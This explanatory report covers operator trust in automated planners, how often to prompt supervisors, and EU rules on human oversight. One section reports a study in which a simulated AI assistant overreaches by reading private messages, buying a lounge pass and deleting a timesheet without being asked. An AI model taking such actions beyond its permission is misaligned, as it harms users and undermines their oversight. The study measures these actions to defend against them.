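T = C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ)

where T₀ is trust at the moment of the change. After one time constant, trust has covered 63% of the distance.

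When Clare fitted the model to the 20-minute missions, the time constant was 410 seconds for all operators together, 60 seconds for those who covered the most ground and 445 seconds for those who covered the least. Suppose an operator trusts a planner at 90% and its capability drops to 50%, for example because the remaining targets are in areas it tends to neglect. Two minutes later, trust is still 80% with a time constant of 410 seconds, but 55% with one of 60 seconds. With the 410-second constant, trust takes about nine and a half minutes to fall to 60%, nearly half the mission.

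Now suppose that capability keeps switching between 90% and 50%. Trust settles into a swing around 70%, with a size in percentage points of

20 × tanh(h / 2τ)

in each direction, where h is the time between switches.

| Time between switches | Trust with τ = 410 seconds | Trust with τ = 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 52% to 88% | 50% to 90% |
| 2 minutes | 67% to 73% | 55% to 85% |
| 10 seconds | about 70% | 68% to 72% |

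If the planner switches between doing well and doing badly every two minutes, the slower operator's trust is nearly always wrong, although it averages out to the right level. It is about 20 points too low when the planner is doing well and 20 points too high when it is doing badly. If the planner switches every ten seconds, even the quicker operator can't keep up. A shorter time constant can also be a disadvantage, because trust that follows real changes quickly also follows runs of good and bad luck.

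The example applies only if the planner's quality changes. If a planner revises its schedule every ten seconds but always performs equally well, there is no change for the operator's trust to catch up with. An operator might also learn when the planner does badly, such as near the edge of the map, and trust it less only there. The model cannot represent this because it has a single value for trust.

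### How good is the evidence for a lag?

The time constants are uncertain. Clare had no trust ratings from those missions, so the constants are the values that best fit other data. When Clare fitted the missions one at a time, the constant ranged from 1 to 1,200 seconds, the length of the mission. In the ten-minute missions of 2011, the fitted values were 1,550 and 2,000 seconds, so trust would barely have changed before a mission ended.

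A later experiment supports the general idea better. Clare asked 48 operators to rate their trust in the planner every two minutes, and their average rating fell during the mission. Trust started fairly low and stayed there in the missions that covered the most ground, but started higher and gradually fell to a similar level in those that covered the least. Clare thinks the operators who covered the least ground recognized the planner's limits too late to catch up, although their poor progress may also have caused some of their loss of trust.

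Trust may also depend more on how many results people see than on how much time passes. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a robot as it tried to pick items off shelves, and they rated their trust in it after each of 60 attempts. In the fitted model, 92% of trust carries over from one attempt to the next, and the latest outcome adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If the robot fails on an easy item instead of succeeding, trust is 1.14 points lower on an 11-point scale. After eight more successes, about half of that difference remains (0.92⁸ = 0.51).

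If trust builds with each attempt, people could come to trust a faster robot sooner because they would see it finish more attempts per hour. A planner that revises faster would not have the same advantage, because a schedule it abandons after 30 seconds may never produce a result for the operator to judge. This is the most convincing argument against rapid revision. In the robot experiment, requests for help also raised trust in the model, so people did not always see a handover as a sign of incompetence.

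### Robots that searched the same rooms again

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analyzed an experiment in which operators seem to have lost trust over a longer period. Pairs of operators supervised 24 simulated robots that searched a building for 34 victims. The robots chose their own paths, but an operator could take over and steer one robot at a time. The operators watched the robots' cameras and marked each victim on a map. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials.

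Operators spent more time steering robots in later trials. In interviews afterward, many said they could not trust the path planner, because robots kept returning to places they had already explored while others remained unsearched. Steering took more effort than leaving the robots alone, so operators must have thought it worthwhile.

Gao and colleagues infer from this that trust fell, but they did not measure trust during the trials. Only the victims' locations changed between trials, so by the third trial operators knew the building's layout and had more practice at steering. They could have steered more for those reasons even if their opinion of the planner had not changed. The interviews make a loss of trust likely, but they do not show how much of the increase in steering it caused.

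The operators complained about the quality of the decisions rather than their speed. A robot that returns to an explored room wastes time however quickly the software chose its path. Faster decisions could make this worse by producing more visible mistakes per hour, but the experiment did not vary decision speed.

Gao and colleagues divided the trials into three groups by how often operators steered. The group that steered least found significantly fewer victims than the other two. The group that steered most did no better than the middle group and reported more time pressure. Low trust may therefore have improved results by leading people to correct the planner, but only up to a point.

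The same data evidently cannot determine how fast trust changes. In the 2013 paper, the model reproduced the three groups with time constants of 1,800, 3,600 and 5,400 seconds, from the group that steered most to the group that steered least. In Clare's thesis from the same year, a different version of the model reproduced them with 165, 466 and 10,000 seconds. Both versions match the number of victims found to within a few percent, so the data show only that some delay is compatible with what operators did.

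### Priming operators to trust the planner less

If people can trust a planner too much, lowering their trust should sometimes improve their results. Clare tested this with the same 48 operators, who each carried out two missions in the MIT simulator. Before the missions, Clare primed some operators by having them read favorable comments from earlier users, and others by having them read unfavorable ones. The rest read no comments. The favorable passage praised the planner's speed and included the figure that 87% of earlier participants found it fast enough. According to the unfavorable passage, 53% disagreed with the planner's plans.

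The favorable comments raised trust, but across all 48 operators, the area covered was practically the same whichever passage they had read. Operators who had read the criticism destroyed more targets by mistake, perhaps because they had less attention to spare for their orders.

Among the 18 operators who played video games at least once a week, those who had read the criticism covered 66.0% of the area on average, compared with 59.6% for those who had read the praise. The gamers who had read the praise gave trust ratings that were 35% higher on average. Those who had read the criticism created more search tasks and looked at new plans more often, without being significantly busier. Operators in the best missions of the earlier experiment had behaved in much the same way.

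This is thin evidence for a causal effect. The comparison is between groups of five and six people, and the difference in coverage is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Clare chose to analyze gamers separately after seeing that they worked faster and were unevenly spread across another part of the experiment. Choosing subgroups after seeing the data makes chance findings more likely. A later journal article, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reports the 10% improvement in its abstract and calls the effect on performance substantial, which is a stronger claim than these figures justify.

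Still, lower trust could plausibly help with a planner that neglects remote parts of the map. If the planner had searched better than people do, the same criticism would probably have made results worse by encouraging needless interventions. Designers should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which may mean warning new operators about specific weaknesses instead of trying to make them confident.

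### Ratings and behavior can part ways

The experiment also shows why a trust rating cannot be used to measure compliance. Among the 30 operators who seldom or never played video games, the comments changed how much they said they trusted the planner but had no significant effect on their behavior or performance. One participant wrote that it was easier to just trust the planner when a lot was happening. Clare doubts that this was trust, since a busy operator may accept a plan for lack of time to improve it. Fast prompts could raise compliance in this way while trust stayed the same or fell.

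Operators' feelings about the system can also change without affecting results. Clare showed operators a graph of their progress next to a reference line, which was set high for some and low for others. Of those shown the high line, 79% wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those shown the low one. The high-line group's confidence was also 30% lower, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered. An employer who measured only coverage would have missed the problem.

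Researchers need to include some bad advice in their studies and measure separately how often people accept good advice and bad advice. In the studies reported by Park, a single acceptance rate would have combined people's greater use of good algorithms with their lesser use of bad ones.

### An experiment on revision frequency

None of these studies varied how often a system revised its decisions while keeping the quality of those decisions constant. The 2010 experiment with the MIT simulator came closest. Many of its participants were frustrated with the planner, but more frequent prompts also gave them more work and more up-to-date plans, so their frustration could have come from the frequency of the prompts, the added work or the changed plans.

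Clare's model implies that revision frequency should have no direct effect on trust, because in the model trust depends only on how performance compares with expectations. But one participant wrote that trust fell every time an unexpected path appeared on the screen. If that reaction is common, more frequent path changes will lower operators' trust in a planner even when every new path is as good as the old one.

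An experiment could test how the frequency of revisions affects trust by giving two groups the same mission. One group would see a revised plan every 30 seconds and the other every two minutes. Each revision would replace tasks that no vehicle had started with alternatives that scored the same. Operators would not have to approve the revisions, which would keep the groups' workloads similar. Every few minutes, they would rate their trust and accept or reject a proposed plan. Some proposals would be deliberately poor. If the group with more revisions gave lower ratings and rejected more good plans, the frequent revisions themselves would be causing harm.

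A third group could see the same rapid revisions and a running record of the results of completed tasks. If their trust recovered, the low trust would have come from not seeing results, and a designer could fix it without slowing the planner. If their trust stayed low, the revisions themselves would be the cause, and the designer would have to reduce their number or hide most of them.

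## Whether operators can be protected by controlling the pace

If the harm comes only from how often people must handle new decisions, a designer could keep the planner fast and slow down the prompts. Operators would then get much of the benefit of fresh plans at a pace they can manage.

### A dial for the prompt interval

Clare and colleagues tested this idea in 2012 by adding a dial to the MIT simulator. Operators could set the time between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 operators carried out three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. The researchers randomized and balanced the order. As before, operators could also open the comparison of plans without a prompt.

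Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 trials (62%), and in those trials they changed the interval 2.4 times on average. The averages in the table leave out ten trials in which the operator turned the prompts off.

| Measure | 30-second start | 45-second start | 120-second start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who changed the interval | 17 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Average interval during the mission (mean) | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
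| Average interval during the mission (median) | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |

The medians show that the starting interval strongly influenced operators. In at least half of the missions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, the average interval was 30 seconds or less. The means were higher because a few operators chose very long intervals.

In missions that started at 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time. They destroyed the largest number of hostile targets in missions that started at 45 seconds. The area searched, utilization, and the operators' own ratings of workload and confidence did not differ significantly.

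The data do not establish that the dial helped operators even out their workload. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used it this way, since shorter fixed intervals had made operators busier in the 2010 experiment. The time between operators' looks at a new plan did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals (p = 0.466), although many operators kept the interval they started with. Operators were evidently skipping prompts, looking at plans without a prompt, or both, which they could have done without a dial. Measuring the dial's effect would have required a group without one.

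### The same workload but worse results

It is unclear why a 30-second start made operators do worse. Average workload does not explain it if they looked at plans about equally often and were about equally busy.

Average utilization may hide a period of overload at the start. An operator who is busy 80% of the time for five minutes and 50% for the next ten has the same average as one who is busy 60% of the time throughout. But the first operator spends five minutes above the level at which performance may suffer, and the vehicles cannot track targets they have not yet found. This explanation would fit operators who began at 30 seconds and then increased the setting, but not the many who left it unchanged.

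Clare and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average prompt interval during a mission and any measure of performance. This does not support another possible explanation, that the prompts made operators look at plans at the wrong moments. An operator who stops identifying a target to answer a tone spends no more time on the plan than one who finishes the target first, but is more likely to lose track of something. Even a prompt that the operator ignores can distract, and utilization does not count it as work. A 15-minute mission has room for 30 prompts at the shortest starting interval and only seven at the longest. If prompts did harm in this way, operators who heard fewer should have performed better.

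Differences between the missions may also explain the lower scores at 30 seconds. Clare and colleagues describe the three missions as different but similar in difficulty, and do not say whether they rotated them among the starting intervals. If the 30-second start was always paired with the same mission, and its targets were a little harder to find, scores would be lower even if workload were the same. The 2010 experiment also found that operators did best at 45 seconds, which counts against this explanation unless both experiments paired the same missions with the same intervals.

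The experiment is therefore weak evidence about why fast prompts do harm, but it is still useful to designers. People with equal workloads may still perform differently, so a designer who checks only how busy they are may miss a problem. Many people also stay near the default interval, so its value matters even when they can change it. Long intervals have a drawback too, since an operator who chooses 360 seconds may not hear about a better plan for six minutes.

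### Prompting only when there is something to decide

A timer can prompt an operator when nothing important has changed. The simulator later avoided this by prompting operators only when a new schedule was at least 5% better. Clare and colleagues did not test other thresholds, so their experiment does not show how much this rule helped.

The rule removes prompts in quiet periods but doesn't limit them in busy ones. Suppose the operator gets a prompt whenever the current schedule falls 5% behind the best available one. If it falls behind by 1% a minute in a quiet period and 10% a minute when many targets are appearing, the operator gets a prompt every five minutes in the first case and every 30 seconds in the second, when they have the least time to answer. A minimum gap between prompts of, say, 45 seconds would set a limit.

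A threshold also hides every improvement that the planner scores at less than 5%. This is harmless if the planner's score reflects what the operator wants. But if the planner gives too little weight to hostile targets, the operator may never see a prompt for a change that matters a great deal to them.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, propose comparing the plan with the operator's intent instead. In their design, a person sends a robot across a map with enemies on it and chooses a balance between going quickly, going stealthily and saving fuel. The robot can work out a new path in less than two seconds, but it prompts the person when the current path no longer matches the chosen balance. The software measures the match as

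similarity = (h · o) / (|h| × |o|)

Here o lists the path's distance, exposure to the enemy and fuel use, each on a scale from 0 for the best available path to 1 for the worst. The list h has a value near 0 for a factor the person wants to keep low and near 1 for a factor they will accept being high. For someone who cares only about stealth, h is about (1, 0, 1). A long but well-hidden path with o = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.99. If an enemy moves close to the path and exposure rises to 0.9, the score drops to 0.80.

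In this design, the threshold is the path's score when the person chose it, so even a slight drift counts. To keep the robot from prompting people too often, Shaikh and Goodrich require a routine timed prompt between any two prompts about intent. They also propose a prompt when the new path passes an obstacle on the other side, because the person may care about that even if the balance of costs is the same.

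The formula can miss a change for the worse because it compares the proportions of the three costs, not their size. If the costs double from (0.45, 0.05, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), the score is 0.99 both times and the person gets no prompt about intent, although the path is worse on all three. The software also can't tell when people change their minds, so the design includes a button for pausing the robot and choosing a new path. Shaikh and Goodrich describe the design and their plans to test it with users but report no results, so its effect on workload and performance remains unknown.

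### Grouping, waiting and ranking

When several requests arrive close together, a system can hold them and present them as a group. This helps more when later requests replace earlier ones. If a planner produces four schedules in two minutes, the operator needs to see only the last, so grouping removes three of the four reviews. But if an AI agent asks to run four commands, the operator still has to answer each request.

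In the second case, grouping saves only the time it takes to switch to the requests and back. Suppose an operator gets 12 requests an hour, each request takes 10 seconds to answer, and switching there and back takes 5 seconds. Answering them one by one takes 180 seconds, and answering them in three groups of four takes 135. If the requests arrive every five minutes, the operator saves 45 seconds an hour, but each request waits seven and a half minutes on average. That delay would outweigh the time saved if the agent can do nothing while it waits.

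Grouping requests can also hide a dangerous one among harmless ones, especially if one button approves them all. Or it might make people more careful, because a group is more likely than a single request to contain a problem. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but the same may not hold for bundles of unrelated commands, because they don't explain what the agent is trying to do, as a plan does.

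Another remedy is to hold a prompt until the person reaches a break between tasks. This could prevent many of the wrong steps people take after an interruption, though they would resume their work only a little faster.

Waiting for the end of the current task takes little time if tasks are short. Waiting until the operator has nothing left to do is another matter. In the simple queue model with random arrivals, the average wait for such a moment is

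ρτ / (1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the operator's utilization from other tasks and τ is the average time per task. With 12-second tasks, the wait is 13 seconds at 40% utilization, a minute and a half at 70% and 18 minutes at 90%. A system that waits for a quiet moment therefore works best for people who hardly need it, and it can keep an urgent plan from a busy operator for much of a shift. It needs a deadline after which it prompts anyway.

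Ranking alerts by severity lets people deal with the serious ones first, although it does not reduce the total number. The effect can be large when few alerts rank as serious. The table shows the average wait before an operator at 90% utilization turns to an alert, in the same model with 12-second tasks.

| Ranking | Wait for high-priority alerts | Wait for other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 seconds | 108 seconds |
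| 5% ranked high | 11 seconds | 113 seconds |
| 87% ranked high | 50 seconds | 498 seconds |

When 5% of alerts are ranked high, operators reach the urgent ones almost ten times sooner, and the others wait only slightly longer. Ranking could help much less at the Milford Haven refinery, where the system displayed 87% of its alarms as high priority. Even at a load the operators could handle, the few truly urgent alarms would have had the same 50-second wait as everything else in the top group.

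The main danger is that the system will rank a serious alert too low. In the table, such an alert waits only five seconds longer than it would without ranking, because operators in the model eventually deal with every alert. In practice, people may never reach the bottom of the list, or may not look properly when they do, like the analysts in Bono's phishing trial who missed malicious emails that the agent had marked as harmless.

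### Letting operators change the planner's goals

Operators may look at new plans repeatedly because the planner keeps proposing things they don't want. If so, a designer could reduce how often they look by letting operators tell the planner what they want. Clare and colleagues tested this with 30 participants in three groups of ten. One group used a planner with fixed goals. The second could choose one of five goals at a time: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could choose any combination of the five.

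Each participant carried out two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with new orders every five minutes. An early order might be to search without destroying anything, and a later one to destroy all hostile targets.

Participants who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, which suggests they understood the situation better. They also replied to two messages faster than those with fixed goals during the mission with changing orders. But the groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, utilization or average time spent comparing plans. The tool may have left people some spare attention, but it did not reduce their measured workload.

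Participants who could choose only one goal found more targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the top priority. But they also changed the planner's goals an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine goals. Three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If those three had been spread at random among the 30 participants, the chance of all of them landing in this group would have been about 3%. Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent changes made mistakes more likely.

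Prioritizing one goal can also lead the vehicles to neglect something the operator assumes they are still doing. When operators prioritized covering ground, the vehicles ignored the operators' own search tasks and stopped actively tracking targets they had already found. The planner gave a selected goal a weight of 1 and most unselected goals a weight of 0.05, so a plan could score very well on the selected goal despite neglecting others.

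The mission with changing orders kept operators busier, but they found 11% more targets in it. The missions were not identical, and one began with an explicit order to search. Still, the extra messages evidently did little harm, perhaps because operators learned from them what mattered at the time.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users of AI agents could avoid many permission prompts by setting rules beforehand for what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules in August 2026 with people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or deleting an old timesheet.

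One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The table shows the results before adjustment.

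| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, participants with advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Yan had assigned the first participants at random and later recruited more for the rules group alone. In the initial sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, participants with rules blocked 25.0 points less than those who approved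 every action (9.8 to 40.2). This comparison is fairer because everyone in it was randomly assigned, but it is less precise than the one from the full sample.

The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts.

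It is less clear why they approved so many. People who objected strongly to an action could ban it in advance, so those who still got prompts may already have been more lenient. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because even counting the automatic decisions, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% when people approved every action.

Haste does not explain the result either, since people with advance rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt and those who approved everything spent about 8. Harmless prompts also did not crowd out the risky ones in the rules group, where overreach made up about 52% of prompts, compared with 39% in the group that approved everything. If people check more carefully when a larger share of requests deserves refusal, the rules group should have refused more. Writing rules may have made participants feel that the risky actions were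 already under control, or a request that had passed through a rule may have seemed more legitimate. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so the experiment cannot confirm either explanation.

Firmer rules would have helped, up to a point. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all 35 had, and nothing else had changed, the rules group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about as much as the group with automated review. The other three kinds of action each included both necessary steps and overreach, so a broad ban would have stopped useful work. The "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 necessary actions.

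Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome. In the rules group, 31 participants got a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them approved it. Excluding that call, the rules group still approved 61% of overreach prompts, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. But nobody's real money or messages were at risk, and people might write stricter rules for their own accounts.

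Advance rules also leave users unaware of actions the rules don't cover. Five of the 18 actions fit none of the four kinds and went ahead without a prompt. Yan sorted the actions by hand for this experiment, but a real product would need software to decide which rule applies. Yan built such a system and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but increased the share of other tools stopped unnecessarily from 4% to 7%.

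Yan suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, how many prompts it is likely to produce. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer a narrower rule that allows messages to that person and still asks about strangers. For actions that users can undo, Yan suggests replacing the approval prompt with a short countdown during which they can cancel.

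### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main human oversight duties to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online version with amendments up to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. The provision also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of.

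Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, sets no maximum decision rate, no minimum time for review and no limit on the number of prompts. The closest it comes to controlling the pace is a requirement that two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not state how long they should take, and it has exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

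The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can effectively oversee 20 decisions a minute if each takes ten seconds to check, since every minute would bring 200 seconds of work. But the law gives no figure for pace, so the regulator would have to base this argument on the word "effectively".

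These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Those standards could still turn the general duty into specific review times.

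The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more direct advice about pace in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper, which is not a legal interpretation, recommends giving reviewers enough time for each decision. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offense. The paper also recommends that outside auditors check for alert fatigue and whether operators have time to intervene.

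When there are too many decisions to review, an organization can check a sample. As the EDPS points out, this usually means finding errors after they have affected someone, and people outside the sample may get no review. Sampling can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. If a fault affects 50 people and reviewers check a random 1% of cases, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of those people's cases (0.99⁵⁰). Checking more of the risky or uncertain cases would help, provided the system can identify them.

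Employers can also undermine a sensible pace by rewarding speed. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian program that from 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with welfare claims and sent people notices of supposed debts. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Slower software would have given them more time per notice only if managers had also lowered the targets.
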